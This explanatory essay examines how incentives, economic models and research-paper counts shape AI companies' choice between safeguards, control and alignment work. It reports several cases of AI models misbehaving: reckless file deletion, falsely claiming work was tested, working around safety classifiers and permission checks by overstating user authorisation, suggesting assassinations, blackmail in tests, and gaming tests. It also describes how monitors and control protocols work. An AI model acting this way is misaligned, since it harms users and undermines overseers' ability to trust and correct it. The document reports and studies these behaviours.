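# How organisational incentives and professional training shape which safety work AI companies prioritise

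## The kinds of safety work and who chooses between them

AI safety work aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour that nobody wanted. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies have two broad ways to make a product safer. They can add protections around the model (the trained program that produces the answers), such as filters, monitoring and limits on access, or they can change how the model itself tends to behave. Both require money and scarce expertise, which the companies also want for making models more capable. How a company divides its effort depends partly on what its staff think will work. It may also depend on what sells, who holds the budget, and what its researchers learned to do before they joined.

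### One release and its options

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks such as writing and testing software with little supervision. In tests, the agent works well but occasionally deletes files recklessly to finish a task. The company could restrict which files the agent can touch and use a second program to monitor it. It could retrain the model to make it less likely to delete files, or examine the model's internals to find out what triggers the behaviour. It could also delay the release until one of these has worked.

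Anthropic faced a choice of this kind in June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the test results, covers both. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with new classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. When a classifier triggers in the ordinary apps, an older, weaker model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those protections lifted, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it. Anthropic had also trained the model towards a written constitution of values, tested its behaviour and studied its internals. In tests, the model still took some reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

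Anthropic prioritised broad coverage over precision in the classifiers so that it could launch Fable "more quickly", and left the precision for later. It acknowledged in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. By August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It kept the two-form arrangement in the November upgrade, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This shows that commercial pressure can favour a safeguard in June, to allow an earlier general release, and a narrower one in August, to restore some of the model's usefulness,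 though it does not show that Anthropic neglected the model's own behaviour.

### What the terms mean

A safeguard is any protection that a company puts around a model. For example, the filter that diverts a question about growing a virus changes the answer the user gets without changing the model. Most of Fable 5's new classifiers protect against misuse by people. Control-oriented measures, such as monitoring, restricted access and human review, are meant to prevent harm even if the model has aims that its developer did not intend. An agent that handles a firm's invoices might prepare a payment but need a staff member's approval to send it, which helps whether or not the agent is trustworthy.

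Alignment work is meant to make a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act in ways its developer does not want. In an everyday example from the system card, the model reported that it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. Training a model to stop making such false reports is alignment work, whereas having a person rerun the tests is control.

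Training and monitoring can address the same problem. During internal use of a later version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found through monitoring that the model had in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Training had not removed this tendency, and detecting it did not remove it either.

Foundational alignment research is long-term alignment work with no expected use in current products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes several strands under the heading "safety by design". One seeks mathematical proofs that a system's risk stays below a set threshold. Another tries to precisely define terms such as agency and optimisation, which researchers mostly use loosely. Compared with ordinary testing, this work is like calculating what load a bridge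 will bear instead of driving lorries across it.

Two further kinds of work supply information. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, but does not fix them. In one evaluation of Mythos 5, Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in using language models and asked them to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outscored all three teams with specialists in plant disease, which suggested that the model could stand in for some scarce expertise. Interpretability research tries to read what a model is computing from its internal workings, instead of relying on what the model says. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model internally represented some of the reckless actions as transgressions while it was taking them.

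Neither kind belongs wholly to alignment or to control, because a worrying result might lead a company either to retrain the model or to watch it more closely. The same is true of model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately build to show a bad tendency so that they can study it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) counts all three as "alignment efforts" because they might keep misaligned systems out of use, even though they do not themselves make a system more aligned. Anyone comparing spending on control with spending on alignment has to decide where to put this middle group, and the decision can change the result.

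### Alignment work that sells

Alignment work, like safeguards, can have a business case. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but Delaney and colleagues explain that its largest benefit to companies is making systems much more helpful. A raw language model tends to continue whatever text it receives, whereas a model trained with RLHF responds to the request. RLHF also makes offensive answers less likely, which protects a company's reputation.

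The same procedure can serve different ends, depending on what the human judges reward. Guest and colleagues note its use in improving summaries and in teaching models to decline harmful requests. They also describe how OpenAI prepared GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with one round of feedback to make it as helpful as possible and a later round to make it less harmful. An outside tester who tried the version between the two rounds posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down. The model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, and named them. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but it was in one sense well aligned, since it was helpful to whoever was using it.

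Alignment work may also speed up the development of the dangers it was meant to reduce. If it makes models more useful, they earn more, and companies can use the earnings to train more capable successors. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem.

Protections around a model vary just as much in what they earn. Delaney and colleagues judged that control research would not make systems more useful, except by letting companies deploy them in more places. That exception can be worth a great deal. Fable 5's classifiers added nothing to the model's abilities, and without them Anthropic would have had no general release that it considered safe. The two distinctions therefore cut across each other, as these examples illustrate:

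| | Likely to help a product soon | Unlikely to help a product soon |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment work | Learning from human feedback; training against false answers | Safety proofs; exact theories of agency |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters that permit a wider release | Control research for models that a company could release without it |

### Who decides, and what they have to give

Several groups inside a company help choose which safety work it does. Executives set budgets and launch dates. Product teams are responsible for revenue and hear from customers when a filter blocks their harmless requests. Safety teams run tests and propose remedies, and boards or senior committees may make the final decision on a release.

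Companies have written part of this down in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that set out which dangers a company tests for and which protections it then requires. Under Anthropic's framework, subject specialists document their findings, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model bears on the company's latest risk report, its published argument that the risk from its current models is acceptable. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, quoted in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety argument adequate.

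These procedures apply to models that already exist. Much of the choice between control and alignment comes earlier, when managers allocate staff, computing power, access to models and time before release. Researchers need computing power to try out a training method on a large model. Access matters because some of the biology tests on Mythos 5 required a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and a team that cannot obtain such a version cannot run those tests. Time matters because a filter may be ready in weeks, while a new way of training has to wait for the next model.

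Smaller decisions also influence the values that a model's behaviour reflects. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) lists the data on people's preferences, the instructions to the workers who label it, the wording of principles and the choice of benchmarks. Control over these may be split between firms. A company that sells a device with a chatbot inside may hold the customer conversations, while the developer of the underlying model holds the training method.

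### Incentives and training

Organisational incentives are the rewards and penalties that bear on these decisions. Delaney and colleagues consider three that act on the company as a whole: reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product. Others act on people within the company, through promotions, team budgets and deadlines. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, and notes that many AI developers are start-ups running at enormous losses. Personal conviction may counteract these incentives. All three companies that Delaney and colleagues studied began with safety among their important motives, but the researchers left such values out of their analysis because they could not tell how these would affect the choice between kinds of research.

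Professional training covers the degrees, fellowships and early jobs through which researchers learn their methods and what counts as a good result. A researcher who has spent years improving benchmark scores may treat a safety problem as another score to improve, and a mathematician may look for a theorem. Researchers also tend to collaborate within their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, two fields with different methods and academic roots. This offers little evidence about control and alignment, however, because Roytburg and Miller place both within safety.

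### Four claims that need different evidence

Critics of the companies often run together four claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that incentives favour work that brings benefits soon. Guest and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. A company that spends on distant risks is at a disadvantage against its rivals. Usefulness is easier to measure than a fall in the chance of catastrophe. And a developer may collect much of the value of its systems without bearing an equal share of the harm if they go badly wrong. This last reason concerns captured benefit, the share of a safety measure's total benefit that goes to the company paying for it. Guest and colleagues did not try to measure that share. Surveys of opinion don't settle the matter either. The paper on insurance cites one in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority,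 but their opinions about the field don't show what any company spent. Assessing the claim requires economic reasoning about what a company gains, followed by a check of where staff and computing power went.

A second claim is that these incentives favour control over alignment. This does not follow from the first, because learning from human feedback is alignment work that brings benefits quickly. Early evidence suggests the opposite. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate research concentrated on model alignment and on testing before release, and Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control in a sample that ended in July 2024. A test of the claim would have to compare control projects with alignment projects that are equally far from a product, and include companies' unpublished work.

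Whether professional training strengthens the tendency is harder to test, because companies choose whom to hire. If a laboratory full of engineers builds monitoring systems, their training may have led them to it, or the laboratory may have wanted monitoring systems and hired engineers to build them. Separating the two explanations requires knowing what researchers preferred before they were hired, or comparing people with different backgrounds at the same company.

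Finally, critics say companies treat safeguards as sufficient. *can we make ai alignment framing less wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that control now dominates how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind conceive of alignment, though it grants that control is essential to any deployment. Its evidence is the language of company documents, which can show how a company thinks about alignment but not how it divides its safety budget. A company might spend most of that budget on safeguards and still think them inadequate.

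"Sufficient" is also ambiguous. Anthropic judged Fable 5's protections good enough for release, but warned that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by theft. That judgement applies to one launch and does not commit the company to the view that safeguards make alignment research unnecessary. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deployment but not safe enough for society to benefit. They were referring to better-aligned systems, but the same could be true of a system with strong safeguards. Whether a company is in this position depends on the standard of acceptable risk it applies at release, which cannot be inferred from its research output or headcount.

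## What economic models predict

Whether incentives favour safety work that produces results soon depends on how much of the gain from each kind of work goes to the people choosing. Economists modelled such choices long before AI companies had safety teams, and in 2026 several applied the same methods to AI.

### Work that is easy or hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them well. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results. The teacher has a reason to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity or clear writing, which the tests don't measure. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

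In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention given. The employer has an imperfect measure of each task's result and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus proportional to each measure. Raising the bonus rate for one task draws attention away from the others. Because the measures are noisy, it also makes pay depend more on luck, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that. The case for rewarding one task therefore weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. A fixed salary alone can be better than any bonus if people would do some of the work without a bonus.

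Suppose a safety team maintains a filter against misuse and also studies whether a training method will still work on much more capable models. Each week, the team can measure the share of harmful requests that got through the filter. The study may produce no results for two years, and even then nobody may be able to tell whether it made a disaster less likely. If promotion depends on visible results, staff will gradually shift their effort towards the filter, even when their managers want both.

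Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, with strong rewards only for the first. An AI company could set up a separate research team with steady salaries and no part in product launches. But someone still has to divide money and computing power between the two teams. If that person's standing depends on this year's results, they have an incentive to favour the team whose work is easier to measure.

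The economic model does not predict that companies will prioritise control over alignment, since RLHF, an alignment technique, produces scores within days. But a company can hardly measure whether its monitors would catch an AI model hiding deliberate sabotage, because it has few or no real cases to count.

### Work whose benefits go to others

In the multitask model, the employer wants both kinds of work. A company may also want less of one kind because most of the benefit goes to others. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

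Suppose a company has 100 units of effort to split between safeguards (s) and foundational alignment research (a). The value of each to society is the square root of the effort spent on it, so returns diminish. The first 25 units produce a value of 5, and it takes another 75 to add 5 more. The company captures 80% of the benefit of safeguards, which help it sell a product, but only 20% of the benefit of the research, most of which goes to rivals and the public.

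The company's own gain is therefore 0.8√s + 0.2√a. This is largest when one more unit would add the same gain in either use, which happens when 0.8/√s = 0.2/√a. Then s/a = (0.8/0.2)² = 16, or about 94 units to 6. Society receives the whole benefit of both uses, so its best split is 50 to 50. The company's split gives society a total value of about 12.1, roughly 14% less than the 14.1 from an even split.

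A fourfold difference in captured benefit produces a sixteenfold difference in effort because returns are assumed to grow with the square root of effort. If returns diminished faster, growing with the logarithm of effort, the ratio would be 4 to 1, an 80 to 20 split. The company would still favour the work whose benefit it captures more of, but how strongly depends on an assumption that nobody has checked.

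Suppose instead that the budget is not fixed and the company also chooses its total spending. Suppose too that effort is costly enough that the best outcome for society is still 50 units each of safeguards and research. The company would then buy 32 units of safeguards and 2 of research. The ratio is still 16 to 1, but the company now has too few safeguards as well as too little research. A heavy tilt towards safeguards therefore does not show that a company has more of them than it needs.

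The result changes when alignment work also improves the product. If better-behaved models attract customers, and the extra revenue doubles the company's gain from alignment work to 0.4√a, safeguards' share falls from 94% to 80%. If the gain rises to 0.8√a, the split is even, and above that alignment work gets the larger share.

However, this revenue goes to alignment work such as RLHF and not to foundational research. If the company could choose among three kinds of work and gained as much from product-improving alignment as from safeguards, it would put 48.5 units into each of those and 3 into foundational research. More than half of its safety effort would then count as alignment, but foundational research would get about half as much as before.

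| Illustrative case | Safeguards | Alignment work that improves the product | Foundational alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's best split of 100 units, two kinds of work | 50 | – | 50 |
| Company's best split of 100 units, two kinds of work | 94 | – | 6 |
| Company also chooses the total, two kinds of work | 32 | – | 2 |
| Company's best split of 100 units, three kinds of work | 48.5 | 48.5 | 3 |

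Reputation, regulation and a more useful product can all raise the share of safety work's benefits that a company captures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives reasons to expect a low share for basic research, which has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to competitors. The article also argues that markets do more to prevent accidents that hurt a product's own customers than catastrophes that hurt everyone else. Its author works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance, but the point about spillovers is standard economics and does not depend on that remedy.

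### Racing to be first

Safety work also competes with speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, which is worth an enormous amount. Safety lowers the risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe, but slows development. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

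As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Dividing those resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and makes catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives.

In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical threshold. Above that threshold, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that its rivals caused. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, offers this as an explanation for AI leaders who warn of disaster while investing billions. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the same threshold it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of those resources on safety. A limit on computing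 power could therefore do harm in a concentrated industry.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of racing. Each company counts only part of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results compare the two causes under that scenario and do not estimate the real danger.

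In Gan's model, removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90% of the gap in risk. The contest's share falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removal, and to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Doing more safety research without slowing down reduces risk much less than the common rule does. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%.

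The two models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should slow down when a competitor makes a convincing commitment to caution, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partially, and their response depends on how the prize works, so a voluntary pledge achieves little unless it binds every company.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a system now or test it privately first. When the first to release wins more customers, both may release too early. But if the two systems are similar and private tests reveal little, each firm may hold back to learn from the other's experience. The paper also shows that a firm can bear only part of the harm and still make the right choice. For example, a monopolist that bears a quarter of the harm and keeps a quarter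 of the benefit has the same reasons to release or wait as society does. The danger arises when a firm keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm, or when a race distorts the timing of release.

### Suppliers, customers and market discipline

Many firms rent a model from a developer and build a service on it, so the incentive to invest in safety is divided between the developer and the firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents an economic model of one developer and several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies add their own training and compete for customers. The model assumes that only the agencies face fines or lost reputation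 after an accident, but Tsoy finds a similar pattern when the developer is also liable.

The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The agency gains from that transfer, but the industry as a whole does not. The supplier, by contrast, may invest too little in training. Its training helps every agency, but it receives only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more training, but they don't reach such a deal because each bargains separately.

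The supplier invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage-based pricing discourages use. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but a very strict one may drive the supplier out of the market or persuade firms to do without the model.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and models faults such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which more training data can reduce. Firms in the model therefore invest in safety through alignment work, and competition leads them to invest heavily. When faults cost a firm money, commercial pressure does not necessarily favour protections around an AI model over changes to its behaviour.

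Pinter (2026) finds in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* that prices can restrain misalignment when misalignment reduces firms' output. In Pinter's model, AI agents divert some computing power from useful work to apparent successes, such as passing a test without solving the problem. They also place some value on the firm's profit. As they divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then becomes more profitable, so the agents shift back towards it. This restraint weakens if diversion raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy part of everyone's income, because the agents would still value their apparent successes as much.

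Pinter finds that if every firm spends more on verifying its agents' work, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels some of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity into verification can do better. Both results assume that the agents care at least somewhat about profit, so they give little reassurance about a model whose aims are unrelated to the business.

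### Does outside work replace company spending?

Charities and governments also pay for safety research, but according to an argument from September 2026, some of this money changes very little. A company pays for safety until more would no longer help its business. If outsiders do work that the company would have done a few months later, the company has less reason to do it, and total effort falls back to its earlier level. Donors should therefore prefer work that companies would not do anyway, such as ambitious alignment research, campaigning for laws or working out how to verify a treaty. Safety jobs inside companies can still be worthwhile under this argument, because it matters whether the staff care about preventing catastrophe or only about getting a good score.

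Tsoy's model contains a formal version of this, with the supplier in the outsider's role. K is the level of safety that an agency finds worth paying for, and N is the useful part of what the supplier has already done. The agency adds K minus N, or nothing if N is larger. If K is 100 and N rises from 30 to 60, the agency cuts its own contribution from 70 to 40, and the total stays at 100. The total rises only when N exceeds 100.

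The result assumes that outsiders supply the same thing the company would have bought. If they instead make safety cheaper to produce, K rises. In Tsoy's formula, if doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents, halving the cost of data raises the level the agency wants by about 41%. A charity that builds a filter for a company may do no more than save it money, but one that finds a cheaper way to build filters may increase the protection companies buy.

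The exemption for ambitious alignment research also doesn't follow from the nature of that research. In the worked example, the company put about 5.9 of its 100 units into foundational research. If donors added 5 units, the company would cut its own research spending to about 1.2 units and move the difference into safeguards, so total research would rise only to about 6.2. If donors added 20 units, the company would stop paying for research, and the total would be 20. Outside money for foundational research adds a lot only where companies pay for little of it or don't adjust their spending in response.

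High starting costs weaken the argument further. A company may not start a research programme that would cost it more than it could recover, even if every company would use the results. An outsider who pays for that programme does not displace any company spending. A company might also fund safety out of conviction, and spend any money it saves on other safety work.

The second part of the argument is that outside work to prevent small failures could reduce the pressure to prevent large ones. Companies and governments pay more attention to safety after a visible failure, such as the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents attacked another company. The argument assumes that small failures come first, and that people notice them and respond with more than a quick repair. It stops applying once AI systems are capable enough for the first serious failure to be irreversible, because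 the warning would then come too late.

### Cheaper safety and greater risk

Companies might respond to better safety methods by taking more risk. Suppose a firm accepts a 2% chance of disaster from a new system, and a new safety method cuts that to 1%. The firm can keep the lower risk, or it can build a more powerful system that brings the chance back to 2%.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore how AI firms trade safety against performance. Each firm picks a point on a curve that relates the safety of its system to the best performance it can reach. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve so that the same performance carries less risk, but it also makes higher performance less risky to pursue. Seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep part of their benefit even if people take more chances when using them. Modeling Cooperation,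 the group that built the tool, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* that competition between AI firms can eliminate the benefit of a safety breakthrough.

The exception is a firm that has already pushed performance as far as it can at any reasonable cost. It cannot turn extra safety into extra performance, so a breakthrough always lowers its risk. Firms that care little about safety are most likely to be in this position. A small advance may therefore help most at reckless companies, while careful ones may need a large advance before their total risk falls. Modeling Cooperation thinks it highly unlikely that a breakthrough would leave risk higher than before, because that would require restrictive assumptions about how firms win and how the new method scales.

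Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied the effect of cheaper computing power, which firms can use for safety or performance. For firms in similar positions, it improves safety only if the extra computing power increases safety faster than performance. Greater capability can sometimes help safety too. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI control, argues in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* that capability research increases how much a reasonable developer will give up for safety.

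The evidence from outside AI is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, which found that people offset safety measures by taking more risk in some settings but not in others. It depended on whether they could see the measure, how much effect they thought it had, whether they had a motive to behave differently and how much control they had. An AI company knows which safeguards it has added, has a commercial motive to do more and sets its own release dates, so the conditions for taking extra risk seem to be present. But this research is almost entirely about individuals and their own health or safety, and companies deciding on releases may behave differently.

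Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 made a general release possible, which matches the first step of the argument. Whether the classifiers raised or lowered total risk depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. It might have released either nothing or a weaker model to the public.

*AI Safety* (2024) extends the worry by comparing safety measures to a climber's chalk. A better grip lets the climber get higher, which makes the eventual fall worse. Likewise, if an AI system is certain to fail at some point and keeps growing more powerful, a measure that postpones the first failure also makes it more destructive. This conclusion holds only if the failure is certain and nobody uses the extra time to prevent it or limit the damage. In Gan's model, extra time helps a great deal, because a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36%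 of what it would have been.

### How much safety, and which kind

Most of these models treat safety as a single quantity. In Gan's model, one stock of knowledge reduces every danger, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes the same assumption. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, whatever resources a firm does not devote to speed go to safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that safety slows development and concludes that competitors undervalue waiting. Such models can explain why a company invests too little in safety, but not why it would choose one kind of safety work over another, such as building monitors over proving theorems.

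Gan's model comes close to predicting how a company would divide its effort between kinds of safety work. It separates the danger of using a powerful AI model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Monitoring would probably do most to reduce the first danger, while a better understanding of how training shapes an AI model's aims would do more to reduce the second. If Gan's model gave each kind of work its own cost and effect, it could predict the split. A company in a hurry might then prefer monitoring simply because it works on the AI model that already exists.

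The choice also depends on whom a company is trying to satisfy. Redwood Research distinguishes developers that make efficient trades between safety and usefulness from those under pressure from people with other beliefs or priorities. For the second group, lost usefulness is only one influence on which safety measures they agree to. A regulator can check whether a company has installed a monitor more easily than whether a model has good aims, so outside pressure could favour control even where alignment work would remove more risk for the same money. A company could therefore prioritise control for reasons unrelated to sales.

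The multitask model and the worked example can predict which kind of safety work a company will prioritise, but only given how well each kind can be measured and how much of its benefit the company captures. In the worked example, doubling the company's gain from alignment work more than tripled the effort spent on that work, from about 6 units to 20. Nobody has measured the share of the benefit that real companies capture closely enough to say which of those two results is nearer to what a company would choose.

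## What the companies' research papers show

AI companies' research papers are the largest of the few public records that show which safety work they chose, and several groups have counted the papers. In those counts, companies wrote mostly about training, testing and understanding models, and very little about control. Papers are a poor guide to spending, though, because some kinds of work are much more likely than others to be published.

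### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. To qualify, a paper had to concern the development of AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and either appear on a company's website or have a first author who worked at one of the three. The researchers went through the websites by hand and used a program to search an online archive for papers with safety-related terms in their titles. They put each paper in the one category that best fitted its title and abstract, and checked their choices with a language model.

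| Category | Papers | What the research tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Train models on people's judgements, including judgements of work that people struggle to check |
| Interpretability | 19 | Read what a model is computing |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources |
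| Honesty | 3 | Make a model's answers match what it has learned |
| Safety by design | 2 | Find ways of building AI that are safer from the start |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms | 1 | Build flawed models in order to study the flaw |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems |
| Control | 0 | Prevent harm from a model that may have unwanted aims |

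An earlier version of the count included only 61 papers. Its four largest categories were in the same order, and it also had no papers on control, so the broad pattern does not depend on a few borderline papers. The counts for the small categories are less reliable. Unlearning, for example, went from no papers to two.

The rules left out work on protecting models from theft and work on systems already in use, including monitoring models after release. They therefore excluded much of what companies do to make a finished model safer.

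### What a company gains from each kind of research

Delaney and colleagues expected some research to stay unpublished, so they also judged how strong an incentive companies would have to work on each category, based on reputation, regulation and usefulness.

Human feedback does well on all three. RLHF makes a chatbot more helpful, less offensive and less likely to give advice on committing crimes, which helps the company stay within the law. But the category also includes debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. Debate is meant to let people supervise models whose work they could not check alone, and in 2024 it was still far from practical use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that would benefit them soonest. The total of 31 therefore includes some research that helps sell products and some that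 may never do so.

Companies had much less to gain from control work. In one control method, a weaker model that the developer trusts reads code written by a stronger model and flags possible hidden flaws for review. Such work impresses few people outside the field, and it might embarrass a company because it assumes the company's product could have unwanted intentions. Delaney and colleagues knew of no regulation concerning it, so its main commercial benefit was wider deployment.

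Companies had even less incentive to pursue safety by design. The public pays little attention to speculative long-term research, and a government can hardly require companies to make a discovery. The research would not improve products soon either, because a system with proven safety might at first be simpler and less capable than its rivals. A British government agency has put £59 million into one version of this research, so the work does not depend entirely on the companies.

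Model organisms could harm a company. News that it had built a deceptive model might alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. A court might also be more likely to find the company negligent after an accident if its own research had shown that its products might be unsafe. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out to Delaney and colleagues that this depends on what the company expects to find. If researchers struggled to build deceptive models, that would suggest alignment is easier than feared and weaken the case for regulation.

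The three incentives match the paper counts fairly well, but the same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so their forecasts are a better test.

### How the forecasts turned out

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more research on control if outsiders showed that it worked. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain unattractive to companies, though they thought Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered model organisms, might continue working on them anyway. The reader on LessWrong asked why control was not also listed as neglected, since it had no papers and companies had few incentives to pursue it. The objection is fair, because although Delaney and colleagues found nothing in control that conflicted with companies' interests, they also found little that would make companies pursue it.

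Work on control did grow, and the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, describes published work or plans from all three that Delaney and colleagues studied. OpenAI has explained how it monitors the AI agents that write code for its staff. A second model reads each agent's whole conversation, including its written reasoning, and raises an alert if an action seems to conflict with the user's intentions or company rules. Google DeepMind's technical plan of April 2025 has two lines of defence against misalignment, one in the model and one in the system around it. Before deployment, the company would argue either that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm or that the company's safeguards would catch any attempt. Anthropic has promised in its safety policy to have AI check the logs of all critical development work.

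It is unclear whether outsiders' results persuaded the companies to do more work on control. The companies may have had more use for it once capable agents were working on their own systems. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that internal use itself needs attention once a model has strong hacking skills. If the companies expanded control work for this reason, they were responding to its usefulness, the incentive that had seemed weak in 2024.

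Two newer counts do not show how much control research these three companies published. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* sorts their safety papers up to March 2025 into eight categories, none of which is control. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) has a control category, but it covers papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

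| Category | Conference papers, 2019 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Resistance to hostile inputs | 298 |
| Deliberate attempts to make models misbehave | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Oversight of models that are hard to check | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
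| Theory of agency | 27 |
| Control | 9 |
| Model organisms | 5 |

Most of these papers come from outside the companies. Of the total, 107 have at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. The published totals do not break down each company's papers by topic. The count also omits blog posts and papers that never went to a conference, and much safety research appears in those forms. The total of nine control papers in more than seven years may therefore reflect where people publish control research more than how much of it they do.

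The five papers on model organisms fit the forecast, though a similar reservation applies, because some of the 34 papers on scheming and deception may describe models that researchers had trained to deceive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy in December 2025, partly because researchers had become better at deliberately training safety-relevant behaviour into models. Researchers may now often use model organisms in other work but rarely make them the main subject of a paper.

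The fear of bad publicity was reasonable. Anthropic reported that in tests its model Claude had blackmailed people and contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing. A reader commenting on *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay about unpublished safety work, said that many news articles then vilified Claude, and thought the press was punishing Anthropic for its openness. Another reader replied that Anthropic seemed to have presented the behaviour as a desirable feature, though the company's report had called it concerning. These findings came from safety evaluations, not model organisms, but a company that publishes either runs the same risk of being blamed for what it found.

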